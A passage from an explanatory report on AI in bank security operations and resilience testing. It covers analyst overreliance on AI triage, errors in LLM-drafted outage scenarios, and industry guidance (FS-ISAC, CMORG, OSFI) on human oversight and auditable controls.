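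Reviewers would also reopen alerts that the tool had closed correctly. In Bono's trial, analysts wrongly marked as malicious 14% of the emails that the agent had correctly cleared. At that rate, the SOC would reopen about 1,370 harmless alerts a day to catch one attack that the tool had missed every four days. The rate might be much lower for other kinds of alert, but even 1% would mean 98 more false alarms a day.

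### Rejecting correct warnings

Analysts can also reject a correct warning. Let *m* be the share of attacks the AI misses, *a* the share of those misses that analysts accept, and *j* the share of correct warnings that analysts reject. The share of attacks that gets through is then

*ma* + (1 − *m*)*j*

With *m* = 5% and the rates from Bono's trial, *a* = 46% and *j* = 12%, analysts would let 2.3% of attacks through by accepting misses and 11.4%, about five times as many, by rejecting correct warnings. The agent did not necessarily cause these rejections, because the control group missed 18% of the same attacks. Analysts would probably reject more warnings in the illustrative SOC, where only one in 22 is correct, than in the trial, where four in five were.

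*Calibrated Trust in AI for Security Operations* (2025), a conceptual paper with no data of its own, describes how attackers could set off floods of false alerts until analysts learn to ignore them. It recommends tracking how often analysts override the AI and why.

The override rate alone doesn't show whether analysts are right to overrule the AI. In Bono's trial, analysts overrode about 17% of the agent's verdicts, but only about a quarter of those overrides were correct. A manager who saw only the 17% might conclude that the analysts were checking the agent carefully. Planted alerts would show whether analysts' decisions are right, if the alerts include both attacks the tool appears to have called harmless and harmless activity it appears to have called an attack.

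### Loss of skill

Checking a verdict takes much of the same knowledge as reaching one. If AI does most of the triage, junior analysts get less practice at recognising what is normal at their firm, and they may later overlook the AI's mistakes. If a team went from catching 80% of the attacks the AI missed to catching 20%, four times as many would get through, and tests of the AI alone would not reveal the change.

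The evidence on whether people learn less when they work with an LLM is mixed, and none of these studies followed SOC analysts for years. *Trusting the Tool* cites research on knowledge work in which people who had fluent help from an LLM felt they understood a lot but learned the least. In contrast, Tariq and colleagues found that people who had worked on phishing emails with an LLM did better when they then worked alone, but the test was in the same half-hour session.

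Singh and colleagues' logs fit either view. An analyst who asks GPT-4 what a command does may remember the answer or ask again next week. Some of the longer conversations were clearly lessons, for example on how authentication works. The two-year follow-up could help show whether analysts are learning, because those who are should gradually stop asking about the same commands.

One way to preserve skill is to have analysts decide before they see the AI's verdict. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces overreliance, although Singh and colleagues warn that it can make people rely on the AI too little. Deciding first also takes as long as triage without AI, so a bank could do it only for a sample of alerts. Twenty alerts a day at 15 minutes each would take five hours. If some of them were planted attacks, the bank could also track how well its analysts work unaided and whether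 they were getting worse.

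## AI-drafted scenarios for resilience planning

Supervisors in the UK and the European Union require financial firms to test whether they could keep essential services running through a serious disruption. Planners have usually written the test scenarios themselves or hired consultants to write them, but some now ask an LLM for a first draft. There is much less evidence on the quality of these drafts than on alert triage, and hardly any of it comes from banks.

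### How a firm tests its resilience

In the UK, many of the duties are in the Rulebook of the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers. The PRA's *Operational resilience* (2022) explains what firms must do to comply.

A firm starts by listing its important business services. These are services to outside users that, if disrupted, could threaten the firm's soundness, the protection of insurance policyholders or, for some firms, the stability of the UK financial system. Sending customers' payments might be one, but internal payroll would not count on its own.

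For each service, the firm sets an impact tolerance, which is the most disruption it could tolerate. The tolerance always includes a length of time and may also include a number or value of transactions. The firm has to assume that a disruption will happen, however unlikely that seems. The firm then maps the people, processes, technology, facilities and information that the service needs, including anything a supplier provides.

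Finally, the firm tests whether it would stay within the tolerance during severe but plausible disruptions. It can run these tests on paper, in a simulation or on live systems. The Authority expects firms to document the assumptions behind each scenario and include some scenarios in which they expect to exceed the tolerance. Planners can make a scenario more severe by removing more resources or by removing one for longer. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how firms treat their customers, has parallel rules that the law firm Farrer & Co (2022) describes as broadly consistent with these.

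The EU equivalent is the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), formally *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022). Article 11, reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires firms to test their continuity and recovery plans at least once a year, and again after major changes to the systems behind critical or important functions. All but the smallest firms must include cyberattacks and switchovers to backup systems in these tests. More detailed technical standards, which appear in Advisera's *Article 25*, require firms to test suppliers' services where relevant and to design tests that challenge the assumptions behind the plans.

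### What LLMs write for an exercise

Many of these tests are tabletop exercises, in which managers and technical staff talk through their response to an invented incident. At set times, a facilitator gives them new developments, called injects. In *Situation Information file & guiding questions*, a facilitator's file from the French government's cybersecurity site (cyber.gouv.fr), six days of events take about two hours to play. A fictional trading company learns that its AI assistant has a vulnerability, then its employees receive a ransom demand, and later a journalist calls about leaked data. Most injects in the file come with questions for the players.

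In *Using LLMs for Tabletop Exercises within the Security Domain*, Hays and White (2024) propose using an LLM to draft the scenario and its injects, facilitate the exercise and write up the lessons. They put the cost of an exercise run by an outside firm at $30,000 to $50,000 and cite US government guidance that suggests at least three months of planning. They argue that with an LLM, one engineer could run a small exercise every week on the system he or she looks after. Their sample conversations include one in which ChatGPT moderates an exercise about an attack on a university. *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* also suggests using AI to identify failures that could spread between connected systems, and to find weak assumptions in recovery plans before a real incident exposes them.

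The Business Continuity Institute (BCI), a professional body, found in its survey *The Year in Resilience* (2025) that most practitioners use AI to write exercise scenarios, but few use it for more analytical work such as estimating the impact of an outage. The survey covers all industries, and its sponsor, Riskonnect, sells risk-management software.

The most detailed example from a bank is Deutsche Bank's platform for regulatory tabletop exercises. Mitchell (2026), in *Deutsche Bank builds AI resilience platform on Google Cloud*, reports that the platform uses data on the bank's systems, logs and past incidents to generate scenarios and simulated evidence for the players, and that it also produces session records and material for regulators. Google Cloud, which sells the underlying technology, says that customers in its AI-assisted exercises quickly adopted nearly all of the resulting suggestions.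 This shows how convincing customers found the suggestions, but they might adopt one based on a false assumption just as quickly.

When one system produces both the scenario and the record of the session, an error in the scenario can end up in the record. For example, if the scenario contains an invented recovery time, the record may show that the bank restored the service within its tolerance, and a regulator may later read this as a test result. A bank also needs to label simulated logs clearly so that nobody mistakes them for real ones.

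### A payment outage, with three errors

In a hypothetical example, a bank sends customers' payments through software hosted by a cloud supplier. The bank has an impact tolerance of eight hours and keeps standby software in its own data centre. Its planners give an LLM the continuity plan and dependency map and ask for a scenario in which the supplier fails at 09:00 on the last working day of the month.

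In the LLM's draft, payments stop immediately. Branches cannot send urgent payments either, because they get customer records from the same supplier. At 10:00, managers decide to switch to the standby, which takes over at 12:00. The outage lasts three hours, and the bank passes comfortably. The draft reads well, but it has three errors.

| Error | In the draft | At the bank | Check that exposes it |
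|---|---|---|---|
| Invented dependency | Branches get customer records from the cloud supplier | Branches get them from the bank's own data centre | Compare the draft with the dependency map and ask the team that runs the branch system |
| Invented recovery time | The standby takes over in two hours | The last switchover took six hours, and reconciling the payments took three more | Read the log of the last switchover test |
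| Omitted shared supplier | The standby can release payments as soon as it is running | Every payment needs a fraud check from an outside company, whose software runs at the same cloud supplier | Ask each supplier what it depends on, then run the standby with the cloud supplier disconnected |

The invented dependency makes the disruption look worse than it would be, so the planners would leave the branches out of the response, even though the branches might be able to take urgent payment requests. The bank might also spend money removing a dependency that does not exist.

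The bank stays within its tolerance in this scenario only because the recovery time is invented. With the measured times, the standby would be running at 16:00 and the bank would finish reconciling payments at 19:00, ten hours after the outage began and two hours over the tolerance. Reconciliation must be included in the recovery time because the Prudential Regulation Authority does not treat a service as within its tolerance if its data are unreliable. DORA, as reproduced by Springlex, also requires data integrity checks during recovery, including reconciliations.

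The LLM may have taken the two-hour recovery time from the continuity plan, where it was a target. If so, a reviewer who compared the draft with the plan would find the same figure in both. The EU standards require tests to challenge the plan, and a test cannot do that if its recovery time comes from the plan itself.

Omitting the supplier is the most serious error. The standby would start, but it could not release any payments until the cloud supplier recovered. In *What happens to your bank when AI systems go offline unexpectedly?*, Galletti and Goldman warn that fraud detection can stall in this way, and ask whether banks still have enough skilled staff to run their manual alternatives at scale. If 40,000 payments were waiting and each took two minutes to check by hand, the work would take 1,333 hours, or almost 27 hours for each of 50 trained people. The bank would have to exceed its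 tolerance or send payments without a fraud check.

Comparing the draft with the dependency map exposes the first error but may not expose this one, because the map may also omit the fraud company's own supplier. If it does, an LLM that follows the map perfectly will omit the supplier too. The Authority expects firms to understand these indirect arrangements, but they are easy to miss when the bank has no contract with the supplier.

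### Why a scenario is harder to check than an alert

The main events in a scenario have not happened, so a planner cannot check them against logs as an analyst can check an alert. Records can confirm only some of the draft's claims about the bank, such as which systems the branches use today. The last switchover test can show how long the standby system took to take over, but it might take longer in a real crisis with half the staff unavailable.

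Hallucination is also harder to define in a scenario, which is supposed to contain invented events. *Applications of LLMs for Generating Cyber Security Exercise Scenarios* treats an LLM's tendency to hallucinate as a potential advantage because it can produce more demanding exercises. The argument makes sense for an attacker's next move, where planners may need an unexpected idea, but not for the bank's recovery time. Planners could require a draft to separate invented events from claims about the bank and to cite a record for each claim. As with Gupta and Mittal's citation rule, somebody would still have to read the records, and the citations would not reveal a supplier that the draft left out.

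Staff are also less likely to discover a mistake in a scenario than one in alert triage. When a SOC closes an alert about a real attack as harmless, the attacker may later do something that reveals the mistake. The cloud supplier in an outage scenario may not fail for years, and when it does, the outage will differ from the scenario in many ways, so nobody may notice that one assumption was wrong from the start.

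Players could catch some errors during the exercise. For example, an engineer who took part in the last switchover may know that it took six hours, not the two hours given in the draft. But players rely on the facilitator to tell them the results of their decisions, so the engineer may accept the two hours as part of the story. The facilitator could reduce this risk by asking players for the recovery time before revealing the draft's figure.

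### How researchers have judged the drafts

*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) lists the usual criteria for good scenarios: each should be plausible, internally consistent, relevant to the organisation's decisions and challenging to its expectations, and those in a set should differ in structure. Most of the experiments on AI-written scenarios concern plausibility and consistency, and none of those described below took place at a bank.

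One way to test plausibility is to see whether an AI system can reproduce real attacks. *Evaluating ASCERT* did this with the well-known incidents at Colonial Pipeline, Equifax and SolarWinds, after giving the system source material about them. This is easier than working out how an outage would unfold at a particular bank, because the source material already includes the outcome.

People who know the work can also rate the scenarios. For *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), an LLM wrote 8,356 scenarios about the risks of AI agents in the workplace, and workers rated 450 of them. Their ratings averaged 4.03 out of 5 for plausibility but only 2.96 for originality. A second LLM rated all the scenarios and gave them an average of 4.81 for plausibility. High plausibility scores would not protect the bank in the example, because the two-hour recovery is plausible but wrong.

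*AEGIS* (Tung, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses an LLM to find attack paths, the sequences of steps by which an intruder could move through a network. Singapore's armed forces compared the generated paths with human-written ones at CIDeX 2025, a defence exercise with 46 computers, and the two were comparable. AEGIS tests each attack technique on real machines before adding it to a path, so its paths are backed by evidence that a written scenario lacks. A bank can test attacks on a copy of its network in the same way, but it cannot switch off a cloud supplier to see which of the bank's other suppliers stop working.

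Internal consistency is easier to check with software. Härer (2026), in *Model-Based Authoring of SOC Simulation Exercises for Cybersecurity Education*, stores the facts of an exercise, such as the order of events and the addresses of machines, in a structured file. The LLM writes only the descriptions of seven alerts, and a program then compares the finished exercise with the file. The program caught all four errors that Härer planted:

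- a task that referred to evidence that did not exist
- an event that came before its cause
- a question with no expected answer
- a changed machine address.

The four errors match four of the program's checks, so they demonstrate how it works but can't be used to estimate how many errors it would catch in practice. Such errors do occur. In the French facilitator's file, one inject takes place at 4:30 p.m. on day six and the next at 12:30 a.m. on the same day, which a program that checked the order would have found.

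Härer's program does not check the LLM's free text, so it would not detect if the LLM added to an alert description that the backups were safe. In the payment example, a bank could keep its dependencies and measured recovery times in a structured file and let the LLM write only the text around them. The official fields would then contain the correct recovery time, but the LLM could still contradict it in an inject.

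*ScenarioForge* (Acosta, Kotal and Piplai, 2026) goes further and treats everything the LLM writes as a proposal. The software builds practice networks for cyber exercises, and it accepts a proposed component only if it matches one in a catalogue of working parts. From 50 written requests, it produced 50 network designs that could be built. An LLM working without ScenarioForge produced 41, even with all the guidance the researchers could give it. Within ScenarioForge, a smaller, freely available model did as well as a leading commercial one, which suggests that the checks mattered more than the choice of model.

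A bank's closest equivalent to this catalogue is its dependency map. The catalogue is complete because a practice network contains only what its builders put there, but a real bank depends on things that nobody has written down. Checking a draft against the map would remove the invented link to the branches but would not add the fraud company's supplier.

Sensitive data are another obstacle, because a complete dependency map would be very useful to an attacker. *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (2026) suggests that smaller models may be a better choice for exercises because an organisation can run them without sharing its data. The paper lists LLM-written scenarios and injects as future work.

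### The Journal of Operational Risk study

Sharma's *A global governance framework for generative artificial intelligence in financial risk management*, published in the *Journal of Operational Risk*, has the most specific figures for finance, but it did not test scenarios. It proposes controls for generative AI in banks' risk departments, drawing on a case study of a global systemically important bank, one so large that its failure could threaten the financial system. In a separate pilot using 100 excerpts from public documents about financial risk, the hallucination rate was 14.2% without the controls and 3.1% with them, a 78% reduction that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

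The two rates may be shares of individual claims or averages over repeated runs, since simple shares of the 100 excerpts would be whole percentages. If they are shares of claims and also applied to a scenario with 40 claims about the bank, a draft would contain an average of 5.7 invented claims without the controls and 1.2 with them. Even with the controls, about 72% of drafts would contain at least one invented claim if errors were independent. A single invented claim could change the result of the test, as the recovery time did in the payment example.

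The rates may well not carry over to scenarios. When an LLM works from an excerpt, a reviewer can compare its answer with the text. To write a scenario, the LLM has to go beyond its documents, which probably gives it more room to invent. The hallucination rate also excludes omissions, so a draft could score 0% and still leave out the shared supplier.

The pilot used GPT-4-0613, a version of GPT-4 from June 2023. Using a fixed version made sense for the experiment because it kept the model from changing between the two measurements. But the figures are a poor guide to what a bank would get in late 2026. A newer model might hallucinate less even without the controls, leaving fewer hallucinations for them to remove, or it might make errors that the controls were not designed to catch. A bank would need to repeat the test with its own model and documents.

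Sharma's broader argument applies to scenarios more directly than the pilot does. Banks often validate a model by backtesting, or comparing its past predictions with what happened. Sharma argues that generative AI needs continuous supervision instead, with records of the prompts people gave it. Scenarios can rarely be backtested anyway, and a record of the prompt would at least show whether the LLM was given the results of the last switchover test or only the continuity plan.

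Sharma criticises SR 11-7, the US guidance on managing banks' model risk, for assuming that a model stays the same between periodic reviews. Wang, Kang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Governing Generative AI Across Financial Institutions* that SR 26-2 has replaced SR 11-7 but excludes generative and agentic AI, so the new guidance does not settle how a bank should validate an LLM that writes scenarios.

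### Scenarios that nobody considers

A draft with no errors can still do harm if it stops planners from thinking of other disruptions. Abdelwahed and colleagues describe two biases that affect scenario workshops even without AI: tunnel vision, where people favour familiar futures, and anchoring, where they base each story on the first assumption someone suggests. A polished draft at the start of the meeting gives everyone the same first assumption. Planners may then never think of the alternatives, which differs from automation bias, where they would ignore evidence against the draft.

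The low originality scores for LLM-written workplace risks are consistent with this concern but not direct evidence for it. A proper test would compare the ideas of planners who had seen an LLM's draft with those of planners who had not.

In the payment example, the draft covers a complete and obvious failure. The planners might then never discuss a supplier that stays online but corrupts payment records, causing some customers to pay twice. Switching to the standby would not help if the corrupted records had already been copied there. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects firms to test for unreliable data as well as lost service, and a Canadian forum on AI in finance has called for wider stress scenarios.

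Polyscene generates scenarios with a search program instead of an LLM. An analyst describes the possible events and the conditions for each one, and the program finds every distinct outcome that a limited number of events can produce. Its scenarios for the Suez Canal, which start from the situation in January 2021, included the blockage that March and the diversion of container ships from the Red Sea in late 2023. They did not include the factory stoppages that followed in January 2024. The program covers unfamiliar combinations as well as familiar ones, but it can only combine events that the analyst has described. If the analyst leaves out the fact that the fraud company uses the cloud supplier, the program will not find that failure either.

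A cheaper safeguard is for each planner to list possible failures before reading the LLM's draft. Having analysts decide before seeing the AI's output is too slow for most alerts, but a bank writes far fewer scenarios, and an hour per person is a small part of the cost of an exercise. It helps if the staff who deal with the fraud company every week also write lists, because they are more likely than the LLM or the planners to know where its software runs.

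## Guidance written by the financial industry's own bodies

Financial industry associations have published advice on most of the problems described so far, including invented evidence, overreliance and suppliers that several firms share. The advice is voluntary, although public authorities help run some of the groups that write it. In February 2024, one association told security teams to let AI recommend actions but not take them. By June 2026, a British group was advising firms to explore automating their first response to an attack.

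### 2024: AI recommends and people act

The Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC) is a non-profit organisation whose member firms share information about cyber threats. FS-ISAC released six white papers on AI, according to FutureCIO's *FS-ISAC releases guidance on AI risks for the financial industry*. The one for security teams is *Building AI Into Cyber Defense* (2024), whose contributors include staff from Wells Fargo, Goldman Sachs, American Express, PNC and TIAA-CREF.

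The paper recommends that a person validate the AI's output, so that the AI only advises and does not act directly. This applies to older classifiers as well as LLMs.

A strict reading of the rule would also forbid tools from closing alerts, so Sophos's AACT and Standard Chartered's automatic resolutions would both break it. But the same paper lists incident response among the routine SOC tasks that firms could automate and does not explain how that fits with the rule, so a bank could cite it either for or against letting tools close alerts.

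FS-ISAC calls hallucinations a serious threat because they are hard to detect. It recommends checking responses for accuracy and adding filters for harmful ones. The filters would probably miss a VPN session that the model made up, because nothing about it looks harmful. The person validating the output would then have to catch it, and the paper does not describe how.

FS-ISAC's most concrete advice is about how to design a triage tool. In the simpler design, one AI system receives every kind of alert and recommends an action. In the alternative, ordinary rules identify the type of alert, add context and remove duplicates, and then a smaller model built for that type recommends an action. FS-ISAC argues that the alternative makes it easier to trace the cause of a wrong recommendation. The argument is reasonable, and CORTEX also divides alerts by type, but FS-ISAC's paper reports no test of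 it. The rules can also make mistakes before the model receives anything, such as discarding a real attack as a duplicate, and studying the model's reasoning will not reveal those mistakes.

The Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council, a US industry group that works with the government on security, put more emphasis on skilled employees. Its research and development committee's white paper drew on discussions that American Bankers Association staff organised in autumn 2023. The paper came out alongside the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Managing Artificial Intelligence-Specific Cybersecurity Risks in the Financial Services Sector* (2024), which draws on 42 interviews. According to the ABA Banking Journal, the council thought it imperative to adopt AI for detecting attacks and equally vital to keep skilled people who can interpret its data accurately.

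This addresses misinterpretation, which FS-ISAC's rule does not. An analyst can mistake a risk score for a probability, validate a recommendation on that basis, and still comply with the rule. But even a skilled analyst cannot interpret the score without knowing how often alerts with that score turn out to be attacks.

The council also asked regulators to set clear outcomes and let firms choose their own methods. It later asked for more detail, urging federal policymakers to include "comprehensive AI-specific" standards in their research strategy (Mitchell, 2025, *Financial services sector urges focus on cyber in upcoming artificial intelligence research*). In February 2026, the Treasury released a framework of 230 control objectives (Lowenstein Sandler, 2026, *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*).

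### 2025: how many mistakes to accept

FS-ISAC's *Charting the Course of AI Risk* (2025) is aimed at senior managers. Staff from Deutsche Bank and TD Bank led the team that wrote it. It ends with eight questions for firms instead of recommended actions. Williams (2025) mentions two of them: whether the firm has an "AI champion" and whether it trains employees to work with AI.

The paper's most useful question for a SOC comes earlier: what percentage of wrong answers, from AI and from people, would a firm accept for a given task? A single percentage could be badly misleading in triage, because a tool that closed every alert would have a very low error rate and still miss every attack.

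FS-ISAC avoids this problem by suggesting that firms consider separate tolerances for different kinds of mistake. The bank could then accept many false alarms but very few missed attacks, and use planted attacks to check whether it stayed within the limit on misses.

The paper's terms can be confusing because it uses "over-confidence" for blind acceptance of AI output, which researchers usually call overreliance. It warns that AI may streamline work until review becomes minimal, and raises the question of how firms will deal with apathetic workers. It uses "over-reliance" to mean that a team may be unable to work if the AI fails during an incident. A team whose analysts check every summary carefully could still have this problem if the assistant went offline and nobody remembered how to search the SIEM without it.

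FS-ISAC also predicts that analysts will get less practice as tools improve. If AI removes most false alarms, staff will mostly use their security platforms in real crises, when inexperience does the most harm. FS-ISAC gives no data to support this forecast, and it is unclear whether dismissing false alarms, such as those triggered by VPN logins, prepares analysts for a major intrusion. But analysts could lose practice even if the AI made no mistakes. Regular exercises might make up for this.

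In the UK, the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG) is a partnership between the Bank of England and UK Finance, the banking industry's trade association. CMORG set up an AI taskforce in 2024 because rapid adoption of generative AI could create risks for the whole sector (UK Finance, 2025). The taskforce published its *AI Baseline Guidance Review* in May 2025. Experts from member firms reviewed existing guidance and turned it into a guide to good practice, which CMORG endorsed.

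*CMORG delivers a guide to managing Gen-AI risk in financial services*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, lists hallucination as a model risk, alongside bias and output that nobody can explain. The recommended controls include good input data, continuous testing and monitoring, and staff with enough skill to take responsibility for how the firm uses AI. Testing can reveal a pattern that analysts would miss. If one in 200 of an assistant's summaries contains an invented record, an analyst who reads 20 summaries a day will see one about every two weeks and may not recognise it. A tester who compares 2,000 summaries with the logs would find about ten.

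### CMORG's guidance for frontier AI

CMORG published its *Firm Guidance for Frontier AI* in June 2026. Frontier AI means the most advanced models, which can help attackers find and exploit software weaknesses faster. A&O Shearman's *CMORG guidance on frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026) reports that firms may have to fix weaknesses within days, or in some cases hours, instead of weeks. The FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury tell firms in a joint statement to keep up with CMORG's publications, but the statement does not create new expectations.

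Much of the guidance concerns fixing weaknesses and managing suppliers. Financial Institutions News' *Operational resilience group publishes frontier AI guidance* also lists several controls that apply directly to a SOC.

CMORG advises firms to monitor their key systems and train front-line analysts to judge how significant and severe a detection is. Better monitoring reduces the number of attacks that never produce an alert. Training mainly addresses misinterpretation, but it may also reduce overreliance, because an analyst who can assess the Singapore login independently needs the assistant's verdict less. Training alone is unlikely to prevent overreliance, because the analysts who accepted wrong verdicts in Microsoft's trial were professionals.

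CMORG also advises firms to use AI to support analysts, with appropriate access controls and human oversight. Access controls limit what an assistant can read or change, as the read-only rule at Exeter Finance and Tyson Foods did. CMORG advises firms to govern AI as having privileged access, much as they would an administrator's account. Human oversight is meant to catch the AI's wrong conclusions. The two summaries do not specify whether a person must approve each action or can step in afterwards, or whether anyone must review the alerts that AI closes.

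CMORG recommends only that firms explore how to automate initial response and containment. Automation would stop some attackers sooner, but it could also lock out innocent employees. CMORG also tells firms to decide how much disruption to services they would accept to fix weaknesses quickly. A bank could do the same for containment, for example by deciding in advance whether it would stop an afternoon's payments to remove an attacker.

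CMORG also advises firms to design automation and AI agents to "fail safely" and to monitor them for unsafe or unexpected behaviour. A triage agent that loses its connection to the SIEM would fail safely by escalating the alert, because closing it might hide an attack. To do this, the agent has to be able to tell a failed search from one that found nothing, as AIDA can. A long outage would still send people far more alerts than they could read, so the bank would also need a rule for which to read first.

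A safe failure is harder to define for an agent meant to contain attacks. If it stops working before it disables a stolen account, the attacker keeps access. If it disables accounts whenever it is uncertain, it might lock out the whole payments team. Failing safely also does not help when an agent works normally but reaches the wrong verdict. The agents in ALERT-BENCH often closed attack alerts because a search found nothing, and monitoring software would probably not have recognised this as a malfunction.

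### What changed between 2024 and 2026

FS-ISAC advised keeping AI out of the response, and CMORG later recommended exploring how to automate the first steps. This may be a smaller change than it seems, because neither body necessarily changed its position, and CMORG's recommendation also covers ordinary scripts that don't use AI.

Expectations about agents changed more clearly. In 2025, FS-ISAC wrote that AI systems lacked autonomy and had to wait for a human prompt, but it expected financial firms to use more agents in the medium term. About a year later, CMORG advised firms on how their agents should fail. By September 2026, the Internet Security Alliance (2026), an industry association, described AI as moving "from recommendation to action" in SOCs, fraud operations and compliance.

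The speed of attacks was the main reason for the new urgency. FS-ISAC's *Sector Risk Advisory* (2026), dated 19 April, warned that traditional approaches to managing software weaknesses no longer worked. It made nine recommendations, including "aggressively" fixing known risks (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). FS-ISAC's *Updated Sector Risk Advisory* added lessons from members that had access to frontier models.

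Faster attacks make a faster response more valuable, but they do not make automated containment more accurate. The summaries of CMORG's guidance describe how attacks have changed but cite no error rates for automated responses. A bank that followed the advice to explore automation would have to measure those rates itself, preferably while a person still approved each action.

### Canada's forum on AI in finance

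Canada's banking supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), and the Global Risk Institute held four workshops with other public bodies between May and November 2025. The workshops were the second phase of the Financial Industry Forum on Artificial Intelligence (FIFAI II) and covered security, financial crime, financial stability and consumer protection. The Government of Canada's *Final report from the second Financial Industry Forum on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports more than 170 attendees, including people from banks, insurers, regulators, consumer groups and universities.

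The final report, OSFI's *FIFAI II*, contains the views of speakers and participants and carries a notice that it is not regulatory guidance. It sets out a framework called AGILE, which stands for awareness, guardrails, innovation, learning and ecosystem resiliency. Guardrails include human oversight, and learning includes staff training. Under innovation, the report encourages firms to use AI to detect and respond to attacks. Participants worried about adopting AI too slowly as well as too quickly, and one said the biggest risk was "not doing enough".

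The report treats hallucination mainly as a gap in staff knowledge. It mentions incidents in which unverified figures, statements and references from LLMs led to material errors, and it recommends training all staff to identify hallucinations. Analysts' training would have to include looking up the evidence. The report also acknowledges that the technology may have changed by the time a firm has developed its training. The speed of AI's advance was a common concern at the security workshop covered in OSFI's *FIFAI II* report, where 60% of participants chose it as one of their top three internal hurdles in managing AI security risks and 42% chose a shortage of AI talent.

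OSFI's *FIFAI II* report on the financial stability workshop warns that errors compound when several AI agents work on one task. If five agents each did their step correctly 95% of the time, and none could correct another's mistake, all five steps would be right only 77% of the time. Workshop participants suggested that an agent should run on a different model from the agent it oversees. This helps only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes, and AIDA made mostly the same mistakes on GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.5.

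Participants also recommended giving each agent a distinct digital identity. If an agent wrongly disabled an account, the agent's identity in the logs would help investigators find any other accounts it had disabled, which could shorten the resulting outage.

On human review, the final report calls for oversight of high-impact decisions "where able", and of material decisions "where possible and appropriate". OSFI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence* similarly refers to appropriate human oversight for high-impact decisions. In a SOC, it is difficult to know which decisions are high-impact. Disabling an account that releases payments clearly is. Closing an alert usually has no consequences, but a few closures are missed attacks, and no person will review any closures if the bank judges their impact by the typical case.

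The forum's advice on suppliers is more specific and would help with resilience scenarios. It recommends mapping suppliers' own suppliers and running tests in which several providers fail together. In the payment example, this could have revealed the shared cloud supplier if the fraud-checking company had disclosed it.

### Which controls an auditor could check

A control is specific enough to audit if two auditors with the same records would agree on whether the firm had met it. The controls above vary widely on this test.

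| Control | Error or harm it addresses | Auditable as written? | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI output stays a recommendation | Actions based on invented evidence or bad reasoning | Yes | The tool's permissions and a log of who took each action |
| Access controls on AI | Damage from a wrong action | Mostly, once the firm lists what each tool may do | Attempts to make the tool exceed its permissions |
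| Separate tolerances for different mistakes | False negatives and false positives | Yes, once the firm sets the limits | Results of planted attacks and harmless activity |
| Continuous testing | Hallucination | Partly, because no minimum sample is given | The number of summaries tested and invented records found |
| Analysts trained to judge detections | Misinterpretation and overreliance | Partly, because attendance does not prove skill | Analysts' results on planted alerts |
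| Automated first response to be explored | Slow containment | No, because one meeting could count as exploring | A trial with measured response times and wrongful lockouts |
| Agents that fail safely | Wrong closures or actions after a fault | No, until the firm defines a safe failure | A test in which staff disconnect the SIEM |
| Different models for an agent and its overseer | Errors that both would make | Yes | The model names and a count of shared errors |
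| Human oversight of high-impact decisions | Wrong AI decisions that reach customers or systems | No | Written definitions of "oversight" and "high-impact" |

Software controls are generally easier to audit than controls that rely on human judgement. An auditor can confirm in an afternoon that an AI assistant has no permission to disable accounts. To find out whether analysts notice the assistant's mistakes, the bank has to plant some and wait for the results. A bank that prepared only for the software checks could pass most of its audit while its analysts approved whatever the assistant recommended.

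### Is "human oversight" too vague?

The obvious objection to this guidance is that "human oversight" does not specify who the reviewer is, how long they have or what authority they hold. Two banks could both accurately report that they have it, even if their reviews differ greatly. At one, an experienced investigator might have 15 minutes for each recommendation, access to search the SIEM and the authority to refuse to disable an account. At the other, a new analyst might have 20 seconds, see only the summary and need a manager's permission to disagree. The investigator would have a good chance of discovering an invented VPN session, while the new analyst would have almost none.

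Lawyers who advise US securities firms define human-in-the-loop oversight more narrowly. According to an article on Mondaq, it generally requires a qualified person to review, validate or approve AI-assisted output before the firm uses it in regulated work. Regulators have not prescribed a structure, but the article suggests that the key question will be whether a firm has clearly assigned responsibility for the review. Among the industry bodies, FS-ISAC (2025) lists a separate paper on roles and responsibilities in the use of AI.

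The bodies argue in their defence that firms differ. In FS-ISAC's *CMORG AI Taskforce Publishes AI Guidance* (2025), Jana Mackintosh of UK Finance says there is no "one-size-fits-all solution" and that firms can adapt CMORG's review to their risk appetite. FS-ISAC likewise says firms can customise its technical guidance to their size, needs and risk appetite. They have a point, since a global bank with staff in several time zones could have a senior investigator answer every request within five minutes, but a small credit union may have nobody on duty at night. The Internet Security Alliance also complains that duplicate rules on AI, cyber security and incidents already crowd out security work.

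This is a good argument against giving every firm the same reviewer and deadline, but not against letting each firm choose its own and write them down. UK resilience rules already require each bank to set its own impact tolerances and test itself against them. Two hypothetical firms might do the same for an AI recommendation to disable an employee's account.

| Detail | Global bank with its own SOC | Credit union with an outside SOC |
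|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Tier-2 investigator on shift | Provider's duty analyst |
| Records to check | SIEM, VPN and account changes | SIEM and account changes |
| Time limit | 5 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Authority | Can disable or restore any employee account | Can disable accounts, but only the credit union's IT manager can restore them |
| If nobody answers | Request goes to the shift manager | Software disables the account until morning |
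| Planted attacks per year | 60 | 20 |

The firms have made different choices, but an auditor could check every entry. Writing these choices down also exposes weaknesses. For example, the credit union's reviewer does not check VPN records, so a harmless login through Singapore could lock an employee out overnight, until the IT manager is available to restore the account.

However, a firm can follow these arrangements exactly and still miss attacks. The analysts in Microsoft's trial were allowed to overrule the agent but still often accepted its wrong verdicts. "Human oversight" describes a method, not how well it has to work. A firm could add a required result, for example that reviewers must catch at least 80% of planted attacks that the AI appears to have called harmless. This would fit the Coordinating Council's request for clear outcomes and freedom over methods.

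Small firms would find such a result harder to prove. If reviewers caught every planted attack, the global bank's 60 tests would rule out a miss rate above about 5%, but the credit union's 20 would rule out only a rate above 14%. The credit union could get a tighter figure by pooling its results with those of other firms that use the same provider, as long as the same analysts review all their alerts under the same rules.

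## A 230-item control framework applied to a triage tool

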